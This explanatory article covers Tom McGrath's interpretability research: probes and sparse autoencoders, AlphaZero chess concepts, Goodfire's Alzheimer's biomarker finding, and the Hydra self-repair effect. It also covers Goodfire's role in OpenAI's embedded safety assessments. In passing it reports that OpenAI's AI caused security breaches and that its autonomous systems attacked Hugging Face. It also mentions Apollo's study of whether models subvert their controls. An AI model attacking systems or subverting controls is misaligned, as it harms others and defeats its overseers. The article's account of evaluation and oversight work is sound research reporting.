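# Tom McGrath on interpretability, from AlphaZero's chess concepts to Goodfire

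## Who is Tom McGrath, and why did he start an interpretability company?

Tom McGrath is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. He was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2019 to late 2023, and in 2024 he co-founded Goodfire, a San Francisco company where he is chief scientist. The field exists because neural networks can play chess, write prose and predict the shapes of proteins, but nobody wrote the rules they follow. Engineers choose a network's general structure and training data, and an automatic procedure then sets its internal numbers, often billions of them. This produces a working program that the engineers can't read.

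### Looking inside a network

In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath used the example of a language model, a network that continues text, being given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model outputs a score for every word that could come next, and a good model gives "basketball" the highest score.

The model first turns each word into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists then go through a series of stages called layers, each of which reads the lists and adds to them. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ for every sentence. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output, and after training they stay the same for every sentence.

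Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Suppose an early version of the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and the procedure moves every weight a small step downhill:

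$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size η is small. If the slope for some weight is −0.2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.002. The procedure updates all the weights together, then repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. The finished network's structure comes from this training on prediction errors, and no one decides that a particular weight should have something to do with basketball.

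McGrath gave what he called "an incredibly low resolution sketch" of what that structure does with the Jordan sentence. The first couple of layers join "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single unit. Layers about a third of the way up retrieve facts about the man, including many that aren't needed for this sentence, because the model can look back at earlier words but cannot add facts to them later. Later layers pick out the sport, and the last ones weigh the candidates.

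Researchers build sketches like this with a few basic tools. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. To find out whether layer 10 encodes whether a name belongs to an athlete, a researcher runs a few thousand names through the network, records the activations at layer 10, and fits a simple classifier to them. If the classifier does well on names it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it.

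Ablation comes closer to showing what the network uses. The researcher replaces the output of one part of the network with zeros, or with its average over other sentences, and runs the sentence again. If the score for "basketball" drops sharply, the part mattered. Often the score hardly changes, a puzzle that led to McGrath's work on what he named the Hydra effect. Causal tracing, a technique from David Bau's research group, does the reverse. The researcher breaks the whole model, restores one part, and checks whether the right answer comes back. McGrath cited it as the evidence that fact retrieval happens about a third of the way up the network's layers.

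A researcher using a probe has to know in advance what to look for. Listing everything a network represents is much harder. The natural place to start is the single neuron, meaning one activation, but McGrath recounted that most neurons turned out not to stand for anything in particular. One neuron in an image model might respond to both the wheels of cars and the ears of cats. So researchers speak of features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that can be given a meaning, and it may be spread over many neurons.

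The leading explanation for the wheels and ears is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons can represent three features. The neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the features ("basketball", "opera" and "Brazil") are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. When only "basketball" is active, a reading along the "opera" arrow gives cos 120° = −0.5, and if the network clips negative values to zero, this false signal disappears. When "basketball" and "opera" are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes few errors as long as features rarely occur together, and most subjects rarely do. But it makes individual neurons harder for researchers to interpret, because each takes part in several features.

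A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. It takes a list x of, say, 4,000 activations, expands it into a much longer list f, possibly millions of entries, and rebuilds the original from that. In a simple version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

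where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries to get it, and λ sets the balance between them. If all goes well, one entry becomes active for basketball and for little else. Researchers find this out by reading the texts that activate the entry, or by having a language model read them and propose a label. They can also turn an entry up by hand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did that in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to the result.

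McGrath says sparse autoencoders took the field from drawing single neurons under a microscope to something like sequencing in bulk. In the same interview, his co-founder Dan Balsam said that tiny differences in how training starts sometimes lead to quite different results. So an autoencoder's list of features is one usable description of a network, and another training run may produce a different one.

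### From DeepMind to Goodfire

McGrath says he began to think that AI "could be pretty big" in 2016, while doing a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics. He moved towards machine learning and joined DeepMind's safety team. In *Thomas McGrath*, a short profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, he says he worked there on the interpretability of language models and of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system; the science of training data; the quality of the human feedback used to tune language models; and the evaluation of general-purpose agents trained by trial and error.

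He left in 2023, still excited about interpretability but not sure what to do with it. He spent some time at South Park Commons, a community in San Francisco, and decided to try to make interpretability useful. He considered "What's it good for?" one of the great questions about the subject. He expected the answer to be "a lot", and told the podcast that "the best way to test that is to start a company".

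That is a less common reason for founding a company than having a product in mind. McGrath argued that customers expose weaknesses that reviewers miss. A technique can make for a good paper and then fail when somebody tries to use it, while another may already be good enough. Knowing which techniques still need work helps a research group decide what to do next. I don't think any such test is complete, though.

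A customer's payment is an incomplete test of an interpretability tool. It shows that the tool helped, or seemed to, but a tool can help even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

McGrath had written up his idea for an interpretability business, and people in the field introduced him to Balsam and Eric Ho, who had been considering similar ideas. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company where Balsam was an engineer. Balsam said that RippleMatch had to rule out language models for some uses because it could not guarantee that they were unbiased. Ho became Goodfire's chief executive and Balsam its chief technology officer.

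The host, Nathan Labenz, who told listeners he had invested a very small sum in the company, asked why they had not set up a nonprofit. Balsam gave two reasons. Interpretability at scale needs a great deal of computing power, which venture capital can buy, and selling something people want keeps research tied to real uses. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Balsam described that purpose as reducing the risks of AI.

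Computing costs also favor a company over a university, since training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a large model is beyond most academic budgets. As for staying in a large laboratory, Labenz observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had published studies of their own models, which outsiders could not examine. Goodfire began with Meta's openly available Llama models and planned to let other people use its tools.

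### What Goodfire sells

In 2024 Goodfire's plan was still general. Balsam promised a research preview that would let people talk to a Llama model, search its features and turn them up or down. He expected dozens of interpretability companies to follow, with products for engineers, AI laboratories, regulators and auditors, and he wanted Goodfire to be "foundational to all of it".

By February 2026 the company had a platform it calls a "model design environment". According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, customers use it to examine models and data, change a model's behaviour, and monitor the model after deployment. Goodfire works in the platform alongside a few selected partners, so the business looks closer to expert consulting with proprietary tools than to software anyone can buy. Its named partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the biology research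 organisation Arc Institute, and Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data.

The company describes two uses of interpretability. One is choosing what a model learns from each training example, which McGrath calls intentional design. The other is scientific discovery, or extracting from a model something scientists did not know. In the same announcement, Ho called interpretability "the toolset for a new domain of science".

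Goodfire made the announcement when it raised $150 million in a round led by B Capital, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its seed round in 2024 had raised $7 million. Investors clearly believe in the business, but the announcement doesn't include a revenue figure, which McGrath's test of usefulness would require.

### OpenAI's approach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to work out how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the two companies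 also discussed a partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Goodfire said no. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays that the company reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That could mean more useful to the world, worth more to its shareholders, or both.

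OpenAI instead partnered with Goodfire and three AI safety groups, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that staff from all four would work within the company. Depending on the task, these assessors can get access to source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and versions of models saved at different points in training, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

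Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main job, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement, is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. The passage does not mention payment. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but he was glad OpenAI would be getting more help with interpretability.

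### Whether a supplier can be a check

An outside assessor is useful to the public only if it will report bad news, but a firm paid by AI developers has reasons to go easy on them, because it wants more contracts and needs continued access. Goodfire's position is more complicated than most. OpenAI recently tried to buy it, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of its backers. Goodfire also sells the platform its researchers will be using, so a finding that interpretability caught a problem would also advertise its product, unlike a finding that the tools missed one.

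OpenAI has some safeguards, including protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication. Goodfire has also refused to sell, so OpenAI does not own it. In February, Goodfire made a broader case for working closely with developers, arguing that real models and applications provide "empirical feedback" that research needs. That is a good argument for access, but it does not answer the worry about incentives.

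The other assessors have stronger protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with conclusions for both the company and the public. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

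Even these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised outside evaluators in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

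How much the objection matters for Goodfire depends on how people use its work. OpenAI's researchers want their training runs debugged, so they have good reason to want accurate answers from a supplier, paid or not. Outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI's models are safe should give more weight to Apollo, METR and Transluce, which are assigned to test OpenAI's safety work, and treat Goodfire's publications as reports from a company helping to build those models.

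## What did AlphaZero learn about chess, and can people learn from such networks?

Goodfire's plan to extract new science from AI models builds on two chess studies that McGrath worked on at DeepMind. Both examined the internal workings of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or programmed strategic advice.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimate better matches the game's result. Together, the network and search beat top human players and the previous generation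 of chess programs.

Researchers had already found human concepts in networks that classify photographs or continue text. But people had written the text and chosen the photograph categories, so the networks may have picked up the concepts from that data. AlphaZero learned chess without human data, so if its activations still matched human ideas about the game, interpretability would have a better chance of working on other systems that outperform people.

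### Looking for human ideas in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. One simple concept is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The team took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

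They drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For a concept with a continuous score, they used 100,000 positions to train each probe, a small model that predicts the concept from activations, and 30,000 others to test it. The probe was linear:

$$g(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer, and w and b are the probe's learned parameters. A penalty on the size of w pushes most of its entries to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The team used a simple probe because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the 20 layers in the network's main body, using many snapshots of the network taken over a million training steps.

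A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what AlphaZero learned, so the team trained probes on the raw description of the board and on a network with random weights. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, and these scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, probes on the raw board and the untrained network scored low, so high scores later on must have come from training.

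The score for continuous concepts is r-squared, the share of the variation in a concept that the probe accounts for:

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

where c_m is the concept's true value in test position m, g_m is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average true value. Take four positions with invented scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their average is 0, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. Suppose the probe predicts −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5. Its errors are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 2.5, and r-squared is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. A perfect probe would get 1, and one that always guessed the average would get 0. At 0.75 the typical error is half the typical spread of the scores, so the probe gets the general picture but can be well off on a single position.

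### What the probes found

The real result for Stockfish's total score was slightly better than the invented one. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* an r-squared above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. That is impressive because Stockfish's programmers built the score by hand and AlphaZero never saw it. But it doesn't show that AlphaZero represents all of the many terms in the score, since a probe could do well on the big ones and miss the subtle ones.

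Many concepts could barely be read from the network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of training, and then their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave much the same pattern.

Some concepts, including threats and material imbalance, became harder to read in the later layers. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes for pawn concepts often scored poorly in all layers. McGrath and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty on w restricts a probe to a few activations, which may be too few to track pawns, since there are more of them on the board than any other type of piece. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

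One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Probes could detect this from the network alone, without search, and were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. But it might instead recognise common mating patterns without working through the moves, as strong players do, and probes can't distinguish between these two explanations.

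The team also examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and snapshot the team tried, which makes it less likely that they had searched for a striking example.

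### Different routes to good chess

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over time. To see whether AlphaZero discovered chess in the same order as people did, the team compared its preferred opening moves during training with several centuries of recorded games, measuring variety in bits. White has 20 possible first moves, and AlphaZero started by choosing evenly among them, which gives log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps it averaged 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. Human games from 1400 to 1800 give only 0.33 bits, because almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four moves.

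Some of this contrast may come from the data. Human records mostly cover fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

A comparison between training runs matters more for anyone hoping to learn from a network. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many players today consider two replies for Black equally good. One is the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight, and the other is a small pawn move on the edge of the board. When the team trained AlphaZero four times, two of the resulting networks gave the Berlin about 90% of their probability, and the other two gave the pawn move between 85% and 90%. Someone who studied only one of these networks would learn to strongly favour one reply, even though training AlphaZero again in the same way can produce the opposite preference.

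Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, was world champion from 2000 to 2007 and had made the Berlin respectable at the top level. Before seeing the other results, he analysed games between snapshots of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely and the version from 32,000 steps valued them soundly. Between 32,000 and 128,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed.

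His account agrees with a separate calculation. The team fitted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win using a few of Stockfish's evaluation terms, and tracked how the weights changed over training. Material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from 32,000 steps on. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess textbooks.

### Does AlphaZero use these concepts?

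A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. In their data, for example, probes could detect material imbalance in the early layers, yet it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's estimate of the winner. Predicting that estimate from human concepts gets closer to the network's behaviour, but it is still correlation.

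To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its moves change. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues did this in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They represented known strategic themes as vectors, or directions in the activations, and shifted the activations along a theme's vector while the network solved puzzles on that theme. This could increase the number of correct moves, and the vectors that best identified a theme in new positions helped the most. So at least some concepts that can be read from the activations influence AlphaZero's play. However, the experiment covered one set of strategic themes, and the hundred or so concepts in the earlier study have not yet been tested this way.

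The other weakness of the probes is that people chose the concepts. A probe for king safety can only detect king safety, so researchers can't use probes to find an idea that no one has programmed. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into parts without using human labels, but most of the parts in the later layers remained unexplained. They ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it.

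### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to answer the question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of that work. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Playing these positions well probably requires something that AlphaZero learned late in training.

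In each position, the search picks one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

$$v\cdot z^{+}_t \;\ge\; v\cdot z^{-}_t$$

at every step t, where z⁺ are the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Such a vector is a candidate for the reason behind AlphaZero's choice. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way. No human label enters at this stage.

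Most candidates were useless, so the team filtered them in two stages. They first took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then tested for novelty by checking whether they could rebuild the vector more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

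A concept counts as "novel" here if its vector fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, with both represented in AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might still recognise the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that many of these concepts are closely related to familiar ones.

They then recruited four grandmasters, whom the preprint names as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

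| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on new puzzles for this concept.

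What the grandmasters learned is less clear. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a control for the student network, but they do not report a control group of people. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may just have learned to look for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's. The researchers raise the second possibility themselves, and argue that elite players already search for unusual ideas. They may be right, but the study could have settled the question by also giving each player before-and-after tests on concepts they hadn't studied.

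The statistics are also weaker than they look. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But by the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.32. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

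In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire described this work as teaching novel chess concepts to "a grandmaster". This undersells the study, which involved four grandmasters. More importantly, the announcement doesn't mention that the study had no control group.

### From chess to Alzheimer's disease

McGrath wants to do the same with models of the genome, proteins and materials. In an essay for Goodfire he calls this agenda "scientific abundance", meaning that people learn from AI models where the models contain knowledge people lack. Chess was an unusually easy place to start, because AlphaZero's results show that its judgement is better than a grandmaster's. A biological model, by contrast, may have learned something true about a disease, or only something about how a hospital stores its samples.

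The main test so far is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the company Prima Mente. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and learned from human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Its training data included cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. According to the trade publication GEN, the model can identify the type of cell a fragment came from, including brain and immune cells.

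Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the model's activations for many fragments from one person and predicts whether that person has Alzheimer's. It trained the classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's researchers then investigated what the predictions depended on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer, so probing alone didn't show which one the classifier used. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to trace the prediction back to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

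This surprised them, since earlier research had led them to expect methylation. To test the idea without the big model, they computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across resampled versions of the training data, fitted a simple statistical model to them, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

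The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the simple classifier used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

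The separate test group is a strength, because quirks in how one laboratory handled its samples would be less likely to carry over. The classifier also did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't just detecting brain disease in general. But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length starts barely above chance and overlaps heavily with the one for methylation, so the ranking of the two could change with more people. Goodfire acknowledges this, and adds that fragment length may track a confounding factor instead of the disease.

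The word "novel" also needs qualifying. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* cites a study that found notable differences between patients and healthy people in how their cell-free DNA fragments. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of fragment patterns across many diseases, includes neurodegenerative disease among those for which these patterns could serve as biomarkers. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had systematically applied the approach to Alzheimer's, is easier to defend than its headline.

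In February, Goodfire called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). That is premature, because the company said in January that validation in larger groups was still underway, and no outside team appears to have confirmed the result yet.

Goodfire also makes the more modest claim that interpretability helps scientists decide which hypotheses to test first. The Alzheimer's work supports this claim better, since the researchers expected one signal and studying the model led them to another. Even so, cancer researchers were already using fragment length, and a team without Pleiades could have listed it with methylation and cell type and run the same three simple classifiers. Interpretability may have saved time here, but finding a signal that such a team wouldn't have listed would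 be more convincing.

A test based on fragment length would also have to compete with existing blood tests for Alzheimer's. The US drug regulator has cleared four since May 2025, the first of which measures a ratio of two proteins, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). Goodfire compared its simple classifier only with other DNA measurements, but doctors would want to know whether it catches patients whom the protein tests miss.

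## Why does removing part of a language model often change so little?

McGrath's other well-known DeepMind study, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), grew out of an attempt to automate ablation. A program would remove the parts of a language model one at a time and measure how much each removal hurt, to work out which parts produce an answer. The study found that for most layers and prompts, the damage from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution to the answer. The method assumes the damage will be at least as large as that contribution, because later layers also lose an input they may need.

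### The running sum

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer of a transformer has two parts, which researchers also call layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, through several units called heads that work side by side. The MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each token's list separately through a wide row of neurons. Both add their output to the list:

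$$z^{l}=z^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

Here z is the list after layer l, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP layer adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model divides the list by its overall size and converts it into logits, the scores for each possible next token. If the divisor stays fixed, the correct token's logit is also a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each layer contributed.

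A layer's direct effect is how much the logit would change if the layer's contribution were removed and every other layer's output stayed the same. The total effect is how much the logit changes when later layers' outputs can change in response. Compensation is the difference between the two.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10.0, and one attention layer contributes 2.0 of it. If everything else were frozen, removing that layer would leave 8.0. But when the later layers run without it, an attention layer that was adding 0.5 now adds 1.2, and an MLP layer that was subtracting 1.5 now subtracts only 0.8. These two changes restore 0.7 each, so the logit ends up at 9.4. The removed layer's direct effect is 2.0, but its total effect is only 0.6. Someone who looked only at the ablation would rank it below a layer that contributes 1.0 and whose removal later layers don't compensate for.

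### What the Hydra study found

The team used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers, and gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To ablate a layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on a different prompt. They repeated this with 15 other prompts and averaged the results. A layer in normal use doesn't output all zeros, so although zeros would have been a simpler replacement, some of the damage might have come from the unusual input. They ablated every attention and MLP layer on every prompt and compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after.

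In one example, McGrath and his co-authors ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

They found a second kind of compensation. Many late MLP layers normally push down the model's leading answer, an effect the paper calls erasure. When an ablation removed some support for that answer, these layers pushed it down less.

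The results depended heavily on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer through later layers. The last layers had few layers after them to compensate for their removal. In the middle of the network, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In the paper, a straight line relating attention layer 23's direct effect to the compensation for its removal explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The compensation was therefore very predictable, but this doesn't mean it restored 92% of the loss. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth.

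At layer 23, nearly all of the response also came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. Compensation by other attention layers mattered more at earlier depths. So the 92% is good evidence that the model compensates, but little evidence that one head grows back in place of another, which is what the name suggests.

### What this does to ablation

Some researchers had proposed ablation as a gold standard for interpretability, by analogy with brain lesions in neuroscience. The Hydra study implies that a small total effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues also say that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so ranking components by the damage their removal causes would be misleading about the most important ones. Automated ablation still gives some information about importance, because the model usually compensates only partly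 for what was removed.

Relying on direct effects instead doesn't solve the problem, because an attention layer's direct effect overstates its influence if a later MLP layer cancels part of what it adds. It is also unclear whether only the layer that supplied the answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or also the layers that would have supplied it if that layer were removed. The paper suggests that philosophical work on actual causation might help, but doesn't develop the idea.

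Self-repair is also puzzling because nobody removes a model's layers in ordinary use. Researchers studying GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, had earlier found "backup" heads and attributed them to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model also repaired itself and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent itself might occasionally break a component during training, and that this "natural dropout" would favor networks with a fallback. They said they had no direct evidence for this.

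### Backups and counterweights

McGrath later advised on *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. The head lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting. If a researcher removes an earlier head that was promoting the token, this head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the removal's effect. Cody Rushing, who co-wrote the paper, had found the same behaviour independently while studying backup heads. So attention heads, like the MLP layers in the Hydra study, can "repair" a model just by suppressing less.

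In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and tested on the full range of training text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was imperfect. The amount varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

Part of the repair came from the division step at the end. If removing a head shrinks the list by 5%, the model divides by a smaller number. In the example above, the remaining 8.0 would become 8.0/0.95, or about 8.4, without any later layer compensating. Small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head also contributed, because their opposing output shrank after its removal.

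Backup components can be very hard to detect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a standard test for GPT-2 Small, in which the model must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for copying the name. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

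A completely dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant head when researchers measure each head separately in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated each candidate twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranked the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grew when the main heads were gone. A perfect ranking of the known backups would score 1 and a random one 0.5. Theirs scored 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

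Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that any part switches on. Deleting a component gives a single measurement, which can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. So they varied the signal gradually. Four models from different families judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The team set those neurons to a "dose" λ, where 1 is their normal activation, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the activation for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted

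$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A part with an own contribution of −0.2 and a γ of −0.5 contributes −0.7 in the intact model, so it pushes against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes −0.2. An ablation study would record this change as 0.5 of repair, although the part followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight.

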